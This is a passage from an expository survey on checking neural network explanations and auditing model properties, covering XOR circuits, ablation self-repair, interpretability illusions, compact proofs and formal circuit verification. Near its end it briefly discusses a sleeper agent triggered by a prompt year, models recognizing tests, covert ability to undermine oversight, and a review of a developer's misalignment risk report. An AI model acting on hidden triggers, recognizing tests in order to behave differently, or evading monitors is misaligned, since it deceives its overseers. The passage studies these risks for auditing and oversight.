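Méloux and colleagues looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive-or (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible sub-network on its own, and 85 of them reproduced the answers perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these sub-networks as a logic gate such as AND or OR. The sub-networks had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, and more than 45,000 in total.

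Starting from a candidate algorithm didn't narrow the search to one mechanism. One study took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for neurons that could represent the intermediate steps. It counted an assignment of neurons to steps as perfect if changing those neurons always affected the output exactly as changing the matching step would. It found 159 perfect assignments, including some for each algorithm, even after excluding those contained in a larger one.

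The same thing happened in nearly all the networks they trained. Under 2% had exactly one such placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The median number of interpretations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, which had only five neurons per hidden layer. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number, but neither that nor preferring simpler circuits solved the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

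Comparing models' activations can rule out some explanations that comparing their outputs can't. Sun and Toneva hand-coded six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a reordering of 1 to 10, and made 100 variants of each. Four algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them. All the variants were at least 96% accurate, so their answers barely distinguished them. Sun and Toneva also measured how interchangeable the variants' activations were, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The measure shows whether two models work alike, but not how either works. An auditor could use it to avoid borrowing an explanation from a model that works differently, but not to choose among the 45,000 explanations for XOR.

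### When the choice affects the verdict

An auditor can reach a verdict without knowing which explanation is right if every explanation that passes the checks implies that the property holds on the whole domain.

Suppose the required property is that swapping the XOR network's two inputs never changes its output. If the domain contains only 0s and 1s, all 85 circuits imply this property, but running the network on the four possible inputs would also establish it, without any explanation. If the domain contains every number between 0 and 1, the circuits might differ on whether (0.3, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.3) give the same output, in which case the choice between them matters.

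The hiring model raises the same problem. Two explanations could agree on every bare prompt and still imply opposite verdicts:

| Explanation | Effect of the name, bare prompt | Effect of the name, prompt describing company culture | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never uses the name | None | None | Holds |
| The model uses the name only when the prompt describes the culture | None | Changes some answers | Fails |

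The auditor should look for inputs on which the remaining explanations disagree and run the model on them, which will eliminate at least one explanation. Even if all the explanations that remain imply the property, they could all be wrong in the same way. Their agreement supports the verdict only if at least one of them describes the model accurately across the domain.

### Information the model holds but may not use

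*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared what a probe could read with what steering could change at eight points during the training of six Pythia language models, which had between 160 million and 12 billion parameters. Probes read the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model from the earliest checkpoint, at step 1,000.

Xun then added each probe's direction to the activations and compared the effect with that of random directions of the same length. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the probe's direction had no distinguishable effect on the answer. It pushed the model away from the correct answer in four combinations and toward it in one. A smaller replication on two OLMo-2 models gave similar but weaker results.

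The one helpful result could easily be noise, as Xun accepts, because about two of 48 comparisons would cross the threshold by chance. The four harmful results are less likely to be chance because they all came from the first 2,000 steps, but the size of the edit might explain them. In the largest model at step 1,000, activations typically extended only 0.038 along the probe's direction, so an edit of length 1 was about 26 times the typical length. By the end of training, the typical length was 2.16, so the same edit was less than half of it.

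The 43 null results show that a direction can be very accurate for reading information from a model but have no effect when used to steer it, at least when the edit is made at a single place. The models may still have used the information, since a later layer may read it along a different direction. The same caution applies to the general truth direction in the section on honesty, which detected falsehoods well but made correct answers slightly less likely. So a hiring auditor who steers along a gender probe's direction and sees no effect hasn't ruled out a violation.

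### Parts that compensate for an ablation

Ablation is a more direct test of use, but an important attention head can look unimportant if the rest of the model compensates for its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which a later layer appeared to take over the function of an ablated layer of attention heads.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the compensation by comparing a head's *direct effect* with how much the correct answer's score drops when the head is ablated. The direct effect is what the head itself adds to that score, excluding anything later parts of the model do with its output. If a head's direct effect is 0.5 but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the later parts have made up the other 0.3.

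This looks like a spare part switching on. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues for a different explanation in GPT-2's circuit for sentences with two names. Some later heads already push against the main heads in the intact model, and they push less when the main heads are weakened. These counterweights can produce the same 0.3 without repairing anything. An invented example shows how to distinguish the two by weakening a head before removing it:

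| Contribution to the correct answer's score | Intact | Head at half strength | Head removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare part that adds 0.3 only when the head is gone | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Counterweight that cancels 60% of the head's push | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.1 | 0 |

Removing the attention head lowers performance by 0.2 in both cases. Halving the head's output lowers performance by 0.25 if a backup component takes over only when the head is removed, but by only 0.1 if another component counteracts the head in proportion to its output.

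If an auditor ablates the head suspected of making the model favor women and the gap between the groups stays the same, either the head had no effect on the gap or another part has taken over its role. To find out which, the auditor should leave the head ablated, measure the effects of the remaining parts again, and ablate any whose effect has grown. The auditor should also do this after deleting a head to repair the model, because another part may restore the bias.

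### Internal states the model never reaches

Patching and steering can also mislead by putting the model into a state that no input produces. Suppose one number in the hiring model tracks an applicant's age and another tracks years of experience. Copying only the experience number from the model's run on a 60-year-old's résumé into its run on a 22-year-old's could make it represent a 22-year-old with 35 years of experience. Its output may then be poor evidence of how it handles real applicants.

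Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this is hard to avoid. In their simplest case, the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Take the first coordinate from the point $(r, 0)$ and the second from $(0, r)$. The result is $(r, r)$, whose distance from the center is

$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt{2} > r$$

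so it lies outside the disc although both original points were inside. With enough patches, the same happens for any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. Grant and colleagues also measured three common kinds of intervention in real models, and all three moved activations away from their natural distribution.

Such a move can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and $Wv = 0$, then adding $v$ to $h$ doesn't change the result, because $W(h+v) = Wh$. Grant and colleagues call a move *pernicious* when it activates a hidden pathway that the model doesn't normally use. The patch may then give the answer the researcher predicted, but through that pathway rather than the mechanism being tested.

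### The debate over interpretability illusions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network in which this happens. Given a number $x$, it computes three internal values and an output:

$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals the input, and $h_3$ carries it. The output ignores $h_1$, while $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero.

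We can run the network on 1 and patch in values from a run on 5. Copying $h_3$ gives activations of $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as expected. Copying along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ raises both by 2, which gives $(3, 2, 1)$ and an output of $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The second patch also succeeds, but only by activating $h_2$, which is zero on every real input. Makelov and colleagues call this an *interpretability illusion*.

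They found the same pattern in GPT-2 using *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. The model had to complete sentences that mention two names. They trained one direction in an MLP layer, a processing step between attention layers, and another in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. To test each direction, they removed the part that later computation ignores and patched along the rest. In the residual stream, they counted a part as ignored if the three main attention heads that copy the name don't read it.

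| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The percentages show how much of the model's preference for the correct name disappeared. At 100% the model had no preference on average, and above that it preferred the wrong name. The MLP direction lost most of its effect without its ignored part, and patching the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective MLP direction after replacing that layer's weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that a patch can succeed even when the layer has learned nothing relevant.

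#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that these results are facts about how the network represents information and should not be called illusions.

They show that in the tiny network, the test rejects even $h_3$, the direction everyone agrees is right. Without its ignored part, $h_3$ keeps only 20% of its effect, and the output is 1.8 instead of 5. But this depends on the length of the direction. The remaining part of $h_3$ is only about 0.45 long, and Wu and colleagues patch along it at that length, whereas patching along a direction normally uses a length of 1. They say that rescaling would make the loss larger, but working it through shows that it removes the loss:

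| Output after patching from 5 into 1 | $h_3$ | Halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Full direction | 5 | 5 |
| Without its ignored part, original length | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Without its ignored part, rescaled to length 1 | 5 | 5 |

At the original length, the test favors the wrong direction, and after rescaling it can't distinguish the two directions. This happens because this network's output depends on only one combination of its three internal values, so both directions point the same way once the part that doesn't affect the output is removed. The test is much more informative for GPT-2, whose MLP layer passes on 768 values.

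Wu and colleagues' other objections are stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of the model contribute to the answer, so one part can matter without changing the answer alone. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues rightly object that this may produce a direction that only returns one particular answer.

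When checking a property, whether any input in the domain activates these pathways matters more than what they are called. A pathway that no input in the domain activates can't cause a violation. But "dormant" means only that the inputs researchers have examined don't activate the pathway, and others might. If a dormant pathway could change hiring decisions, that is a good reason to search for a résumé that activates it.

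#### Planting pathways to see which checks detect them

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether any check can detect a patch that works for the wrong reason. They planted hidden pathways in four language models and made sure the pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt. After each of 1,405,500 interventions, they could switch the planted pathway off and see whether the answer depended on it.

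Measuring how far a patched activation lay from its natural neighbors did not detect misleading patches. On a task about "he" and "she", two such measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, so the misleading patches tended to look more natural than the others. Liu and Chen's check limits later neurons to the values they take in normal runs with the same answer and measures how much of the decision disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version did better in some of these cases but not all.

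DAS was especially likely to find the planted pathways. On the same task, when the pathways pushed neurons outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of its successful patches relied mainly on them. This supports Makelov and colleagues' warning about training a direction to produce a desired answer. But in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful patches depended on unusual neuron values, which suggests the problem may be rare there. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The check would have missed any pathway that kept each neuron in its normal range, so the low rate in GPT-2 and Pythia doesn't rule out the problem in those models.

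### Checking every step of an explanation

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes four axioms for an explanation that divides the model's computation into steps. The explanation uses symbols and the model uses activations, so the researcher needs one function, $\alpha$, to translate activations into symbols and another, $\gamma$, to translate back.

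- *Prefix equivalence*: after any number of steps, the model's translated activations match the explanation's symbols.
- *Component equivalence*: each step matches when the explanation receives the model's own translated input for that step.
- *Prefix replaceability*: replacing the model's opening steps with the explanation's leaves the final output unchanged.
- *Component replaceability*: replacing any single step leaves the final output unchanged.

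Each must hold with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ on inputs from a chosen distribution. Writing $m_{1..i}$ for the model's first $i$ steps and $e_{1..i}$ for the explanation's, prefix equivalence is

$$\Pr_x\big[\alpha_i(m_{1..i}(x)) = e_{1..i}(\alpha_0(x))\big] \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

The two prefix axioms are needed because small errors can add up. If an explanation has twenty steps and each is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on up to 20% of inputs.

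Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer trained on *2-SAT*, the task of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition has the form "this or that". Each problem had ten conditions and five variables, and the model was 99.76% accurate. In their explanation, the first block reads the conditions, 34 neurons in the second block test them against various assignments, and the model outputs "satisfiable" if any of those neurons is active.

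The middle step has two versions. In the simpler one, a neuron is active if any assignment on its list satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which allow some assignments to reduce a neuron's activity.

| Error for the middle step | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation and model disagree about which neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Replacing the step changes the model's final answer | 0.29% | 1.28% |

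The simple version reproduces the model's answers better, but it is wrong about the neurons on nearly a third of formulas. Someone who tested only the final output would have missed this and preferred the simple version. The replacement worked this well only when Palumbo and colleagues set active neurons to an arbitrarily high value. Without that adjustment, the errors rose to 13.5% and 24.9%. The lower errors may therefore depend partly on activations the model wouldn't produce itself.

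The researcher also decides what counts as a match. For the first block, the error was below 0.004% when "A or B" and "B or A" counted as the same condition, and 85% when they counted as different. Ignoring the order makes sense here because order doesn't affect whether the formula can be satisfied, but it would hide the information an auditor needs if the property depended on order.

The axioms also allow errors on a few inputs, while a required property must always hold. For example, the 2-SAT explanation implies that reordering the conditions never changes the answer. But the simple version disagrees with the model on up to 0.29% of formulas, and any of those could violate the property.

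### What each kind of evidence supports

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about a model's internals into three levels and argue that evidence from one level does not support a claim at a higher one. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests.

| Level | Evidence | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
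| Association | A probe predicts refusal from the activations | Refusal can be read at this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This edit affects refusal on the tested prompts | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or it works on new attacks |
| Counterfactual | For one prompt that got past the model's safeguards, a particular edit would have produced a refusal | The edit would have worked in this case | It would work for other prompts |

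In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, researchers judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. The result depends heavily on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", and the researchers blame the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings.

Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual claims very difficult to verify. That seems too pessimistic for a single input. A doctor can't observe how a patient who took a drug would have done without it, but a researcher can run the same prompt twice and change one activation the second time. Deciding what to hold fixed is harder, as they also point out. If the researcher ablates a head and lets later heads respond, the model's answer may stay the same because another head compensates. If the researcher freezes the later heads at their original values, the answer may change. Both results are correct,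 but the first measures the effect of removing the head when later heads can compensate, and the second measures the effect when they can't.

The auditor doesn't have to choose which parts of the model are free to respond when checking the hiring requirement itself. Whether an applicant would have received the same answer under another name is a counterfactual about the input, so the auditor can test it by changing the name and letting the whole model respond. Claiming that a particular head caused the difference does require that choice, so the claim should state which parts were free to respond.

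## Deciding whether the property holds

An auditor can change the name on a résumé and run the whole hiring model to see whether its answer changes. Each test covers one pair of résumés, but the requirement is that the answer stay the same for every pair in the domain. A change on one pair that recurs when the auditor repeats the run shows that the requirement fails, regardless of later results, while 3,000 pairs without a change don't prove that it holds for the rest.

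Because of this asymmetry, the same piece of work can be conclusive evidence for one verdict and weak evidence for the other.

| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A confirmed violation | The property fails | How often it fails, and why |
| A mechanism for compliance | The model complies in this way on inputs like those studied | Whether something else overrides the mechanism on other inputs |
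| A mechanism for violation | Violations are likely where the mechanism is active | Whether any input in the domain activates it |
| A search that found nothing | Violations are rare, or hard for this kind of search to find | Everything the search could not have found |
| A proof | The property holds on every input the proof covers | Whether the formula and the domain match what people wanted |

Finding a mechanism that helps a model satisfy a property does not establish that the property holds. In the ranking model TAS-B, researchers found attention heads that raise a document's score when the query word appears again, yet the score fell in 8% to 39% of the pairs they tested. A mechanism that would make the model violate the property is more useful, because finding a real input that triggers it confirms the violation.

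### What 3,000 clean pairs show

Suppose the auditor draws pairs at random from the prompts the company actually uses, and the name changes the answer in a share $p$ of them. The chance that $n$ independent pairs contain no violation is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%$$

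The true rate may be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from a rate of 0.05%, since a model with that rate would pass 22% of the time. If the company processes a million applications a day, a 0.1% rate means 1,000 decisions a day would have been different under another name. To lower the bound to one a day, the auditor would need about three million clean pairs.

If the auditor had found one violation among the 3,000 pairs, the upper bound on the violation rate would have risen only to 0.16%. One violation would barely change the estimate of the rate, but it would be enough to show that the model fails a requirement that the name never matter.

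The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, an assumption that is easy to violate. An auditor might make 3,000 pairs by putting 100 different pairs of names on each of 30 résumés. If each résumé shows the problem either with most names or with none, the auditor has really tested only 30 cases. The upper bound on the share of affected résumés is then 9.5%, almost a hundred times the bound for 3,000 independent pairs.

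The bound also assumes that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs the model receives in use. Thousands of clean pairs with bare prompts would have given Karvonen and Marks a reassuring bound, but it wouldn't have applied to realistic prompts. The assumption also fails when a model can recognize a test, and that failure is harder to notice.

Even a correct bound describes average use, so it is little help against someone who chooses the input. Suppose a model misbehaves only after a phrase that occurs in one of every ten million prompts. A random sample of 3,000 prompts has a 0.03% chance of including the phrase, but anyone who knows the phrase can trigger the misbehavior every time.

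### Using the mechanism to choose the tests

Suppose patching suggests that the name affects the decision only when the prompt describes the company's culture. Suppose also that 1% of prompts include such a description, and that the name changes the answer in 5% of those. (These numbers are invented.) The overall rate is 0.05%, so 3,000 random pairs would miss the problem 22% of the time, as above. If the auditor instead tests only prompts that describe the culture, 100 pairs reduce the chance of missing it to 0.6%.

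Using a mechanism this way is safe even if the explanation is wrong, because a violation counts no matter why the auditor looked for it, and a bad explanation only leads to some wasted tests.

The auditor relies more on the explanation when the tests find no violations. If the auditor runs 3,000 pairs with culture descriptions and all of them are clean, the violation rate for such prompts is below about 0.1%. These prompts make up 10,000 of the day's million, so that rate allows at most about 10 violations a day, compared with 1,000 if it applied to all million. But the auditor has tested none of the other 990,000 prompts. The lower figure depends entirely on the belief that the name has no effect on them, and many incompatible explanations can fit the same experiments. A sensible auditor would also test some random pairs and report the two bounds separately.

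Knowing the mechanism also helps an auditor predict whether the model will keep complying on new kinds of input, which no count of past successes can do. The auditor has some reason to expect equal treatment of names in an untested prompt if the model never registers the applicant's gender, but reason to expect unequal treatment if two effects of gender happen to cancel. These predictions assume that the auditor has found every relevant path, that the paths work the same way in the new setting, and that the company hasn't since retrained the model. The auditor can test the second assumption by predicting the model's answers in a new setting and then running the model to check.

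### Proving a bound for a small model

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has run. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied whether understanding a model makes such proofs shorter. Their models receive four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and should output the largest. The $64^4$ possible inputs (about 16.8 million) are few enough to run them all and compare each proof with the actual results. The team trained 151 of these models, each with one layer and one attention head, from different random starting values. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

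The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. Given the input 20, 59, 61, 60, the head puts roughly 73% of its attention on 61, 21% on 60, 6% on 59 and almost none on 20, and the model outputs 61.

Each proof combines a calculation that produces a number from a model's weights with a mathematical argument showing that, for any model of this design, the number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of operations in the calculation. If the explanation doesn't cover part of the model, the calculation gives that part the value that would hurt accuracy most, which is a harsher form of ablation.

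Their proofs use more and more of the explanation:

1. *Run every input.* This needs no understanding and gives the exact accuracy, at a cost of about 140 trillion operations.
2. *Check three numbers at a time.* The head's output is a weighted mix of what it copies from each number. If neither 20 nor 59 alone could mislead the model about an input with 61 as the largest number and 60 as the last, then no mix of the two could. It is therefore enough to check combinations of the largest number, the last number and at most one other, of which there are fewer than $64^3$, or 262,144. Order has little effect on these models, so the calculation simply uses the worst order.
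3. *Treat small numbers as a group.* Numbers far below the largest receive little attention, whatever the last number is. The calculation considers them together and uses whichever would do the most damage. If that one could mislead the model, the calculation counts the whole group as errors.
4. *Simplify the attention scores.* One pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest in the table of scores. The calculation keeps this pattern and puts a limit on the effect of everything else.

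| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Treat small numbers as a group | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Simplify the attention scores as well | 4 million | 67.5% |

The second proof, which needs only a general understanding of the design, reduced computation the most. The others save little here because the models are so small, but the computation they need grows more slowly than that of running every input. Doubling the range of numbers multiplies the computation by about 32 for running every input, by 8 for checking three numbers at a time, and by 4 for grouping small numbers.

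#### How much a bound depends on the prover

The 70.2% depends on the algebra as well as on the explanation. To save time, the calculation often bounds a sum $f(x,y) + g(y,z)$ from below by minimizing its two parts separately. Suppose $f$ is 10 when $y = 0$ and 0 when $y = 1$, while $g$ stays within 0.1 of 0 when $y = 0$ and within 0.1 of 10 when $y = 1$. The sum is never below 9.9. But the separate minima are 0 for $f$, at $y = 1$, and −0.1 for $g$, at $y = 0$. Because they use different values of $y$, the proof guarantees only that the sum is at least −0.1.

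Moving the average of $g$ for each $y$ into the first part fixes this. The first part is then 10 for both values of $y$, and what remains of $g$ is at least −0.1, which restores the bound of 9.9. Without this step, the proof that groups small numbers guaranteed an accuracy of only 34.9%. The step doubled that bound without anyone learning more about the model, so a low bound may mean only that nobody has found a better proof.

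#### What the bounds say about a requirement

A proof that accuracy is at least 95.3% leaves about 790,000 inputs without a guarantee, though the average model is wrong on only about 13,000. Proving that a model always outputs the largest number requires a bound of 100%, which is impossible for any model that makes even one mistake.

The shortened proofs give a worse estimate of average accuracy than sampling does. A random sample of 3,000 inputs would typically contain two or three errors and support a lower bound of about 99.7%, at 95% confidence. But a proof doesn't depend on which inputs happen to be sampled, and it identifies particular inputs on which the model is certain to be right. Because the second proof uses the worst order, it also shows that the model's answer is invariant to the order of the first three numbers on the inputs it covers, which are about 95% of the domain.

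#### Comparing rival explanations

Proofs may also help researchers choose between explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe two teams studying networks that learn group operations, which are rules for combining two elements into a third, such as adding hours on a clock. The teams published seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but a third team then pointed out that the proposed mechanisms were inconsistent. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the field lacks agreed criteria for preferring one explanation to another, and consider compact proofs promising because they take account of many of the qualities of a good explanation.

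The models that pick the largest number provide some evidence that a more accurate explanation tends to produce a better bound. When Gross and colleagues replaced the attention scores with their strongest pattern, the proofs gave tighter bounds for models in which that pattern was more dominant, even when the proofs were equally long. Researchers who compare two explanations this way should put equal effort into both proofs, given how much one algebraic step changed the result.

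### Why small unexplained parts add up

The hardest problem for these proofs is the part of the network that looks like noise. Suppose the correct answer leads by 0.5, and 100 unexplained contributions each change that lead by at most 0.01. If their signs are random, they will typically add up to about 0.1, and the model will answer correctly. But a proof has to allow for all 100 reducing the lead, by a total of 1.0, so it would fail even if the model were right on every input.

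The problem gets worse when one part's output feeds into another. Gross and colleagues could approximate the full table of attention scores with little error. When they instead approximated each matrix the model multiplies to get that table, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They could avoid this by multiplying out the matrices, but a short proof is meant to avoid that computation.

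They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, better interpretability won't help, because there is nothing further to understand. One alternative they suggest is to argue about what typically happens instead of the worst case. This could support a claim about how often a model fails, but not that it never does.

### Proving that a circuit agrees with the model

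Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something different, which is that a circuit gives nearly the same output as the whole network. Researchers usually check this on a sample of inputs. Hadad and colleagues require it everywhere in a continuous region $Z$, such as every image whose pixels differ only slightly from those of a known image:

$$\forall z \in Z:\quad \lVert f_C(z) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta$$

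Here $f_G$ is the network and $f_C$ is the circuit, with the rest of the network held at fixed values. Checking the condition means giving the same input to the network and to a copy of the circuit, then using an existing verification program to determine whether their outputs could ever differ by more than $\delta$. The method resembles the two-copy construction for monotonicity and fairness, except that one copy contains only the circuit.

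For a second guarantee, Hadad and colleagues let the parts outside the circuit take any values that an input in the region could produce, rather than setting them to zero or an average, and require the circuit's output to stay close to the network's in every case. This excludes values that those parts would never take. But it can still pair their values with a circuit that is processing a different input, so the combined state might be one that no single input produces.

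They tested the methods on image models that verification researchers commonly use. Their circuits kept the guarantee throughout the region, whereas circuits chosen by sampling could stop agreeing with the model after tiny changes to the input. Agreement on a set of test images is therefore poor evidence that a circuit agrees with the model on the images in between.

#### Small circuits and certified circuits

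To find a circuit, the algorithm starts with the whole network and tries removing one part at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier can still certify agreement. It repeats this until no single part can be removed. In the worst case, the number of checks grows with the square of the number of parts, reaching about a million for a network with 1,000 parts. A faster search needs only about ten checks for the same network, but it guarantees only that the circuit contains at least one part it can't do without.

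Even a perfect guarantee doesn't single out one explanation, as an example from Hadad and colleagues shows. A small network takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and combines the outputs of six parts with exclusive-or ($\oplus$). The first part outputs $x_2$, the second and third each output $x_1$, the fourth and fifth each output $x_1 \oplus x_2$, and the sixth always outputs 0. Equal outputs cancel in pairs, so the network's answer is always $x_2$.

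The first part alone always gives the right answer. So do the second and fourth together, because $x_1 \oplus (x_1 \oplus x_2) = x_2$. The one-part circuit never uses $x_1$, while the two-part circuit uses it twice and cancels it out.

Both circuits correctly imply that changing $x_1$ never changes the network's output, so an auditor could accept either one when deciding whether the property holds. But the simpler circuit is misleading about why it holds. Four parts of the network carry $x_1$, and if a change to the network disabled any one of them, the output would start to depend on $x_1$. The hiring model with canceling effects had the same weakness.

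#### From agreement to the property

A guarantee that a circuit agrees with the model is not yet a guarantee that the model has the property. Someone still has to prove the property for the circuit, and then allow for the disagreement at both inputs in a pair. For a single output,

$$|f_G(x') - f_G(x)| \le |f_C(x') - f_C(x)| + 2\delta$$

Suppose the circuit ignores the applicant's name, and its probability of "yes" is always within 0.05 of the model's. Changing the name doesn't affect the circuit's output, so it can move the model's probability by at most 0.1. That may satisfy a requirement that allows small changes, but a change of 0.1 could still turn 0.55 into 0.45 and reverse the decision.

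For monotonicity, the rise in the circuit's output has to be larger than the possible disagreement:

$$f_G(x') - f_G(x) \ge f_C(x') - f_C(x) - 2\delta$$

If another mention of "snowfall" raises the circuit's score by 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.2, the model's score could fall by as much as 0.3. A circuit can therefore agree closely with a model in general without proving whether the model's score rises or falls between two nearly identical documents.

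Both inputs must also lie in the certified region. This requirement is reasonable for slightly altered images, but replacing "Todd" with "Tamika" swaps one set of numbers for another and may well move the input outside any small region around the original. If a verifier can handle two full copies of the model, the auditor can skip the circuit and check the hiring requirement directly. A circuit is worthwhile when it is much smaller than the model, or when the auditor wants to check many properties after proving once that the circuit agrees with the model.

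### The distance to frontier models

The models that pick the largest of four numbers have about 8,300 weights each. Llama 3.3 70B, which many of the honesty studies used, has roughly eight million times as many. It also has many layers and includes kinds of computation that the small models lack, such as MLP layers. The shortcut of checking three numbers at a time relies on the model having a single layer of attention, so it doesn't carry over to Llama.

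The number of inputs grows even faster. A résumé of 1,000 tokens, with 100,000 possibilities for each token, could take $10^{5000}$ forms. Gross and colleagues' general approach works for any measure of performance that can be stated exactly. This includes invariance to names, once the auditor has chosen the domain. To apply the approach to honesty, researchers would first have to define, in terms of weights and activations, what the model takes to be true.

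*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) proposes dealing with the unexplained detail using *renormalization*, a method from physics. Physicists use it to describe a system at a coarse scale without tracking every particle. They average out the finest details, adjust the description so that it still predicts the right large-scale measurements, and repeat. Some quantities shrink at each step and others grow. After ten steps, a disturbance that halves each time is about a thousandth of its original size, while one that grows by half each time is about 58 times its original size.

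If researchers could sort a network's details in this way, they could discard those that shrink, with a limit on the total effect of discarding them, and study only the rest. Greenspan and colleagues think networks already organize information by scale. For example, a language model tracks topic over long stretches of text and grammar over short ones. Similarly, in interpretability tools, a coarse feature for "scientist" splits into separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer at a finer setting.

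This is a research agenda, and Greenspan and colleagues don't claim that networks meet the strict conditions that physicists' theories do. They hope for guarantees, "or at least diagnostics", of when fine detail can be ignored. But the proposal addresses the right obstacle, because a proof fails when nobody can limit how unexplained errors combine.

Safety properties may be an especially hard case for it, though. The sleeper agent in the first section switched to writing vulnerable code because a single year in the prompt changed. On ordinary text, such a small detail would seem safe to average out, so a method that uses typical inputs to determine what matters could discard the part that causes the violation. The limit on discarded detail would therefore have to hold for every input in the domain.

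### Reaching a verdict without a proof

Developers already have to make such decisions about frontier models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models is low. It covers Mythos 5 and a more capable model that Anthropic had not released. Its central claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight unnoticed, and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior in general is very unlikely to have gone undetected.

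For the second claim, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the way it trained the new models, and its assessment of their behavior. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, it argues only that the expected harm is low. It lists several limitations, including that models might recognize tests more often than it believes and that their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger.

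METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. It worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions.

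Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They judged the evidence far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered the older Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, had also included limited capabilities among its reasons for agreement.

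It is consistent to accept the conclusion and reject much of the evidence, because catastrophe requires both a misaligned model and a model able to succeed:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{misaligned}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{misaligned})$$

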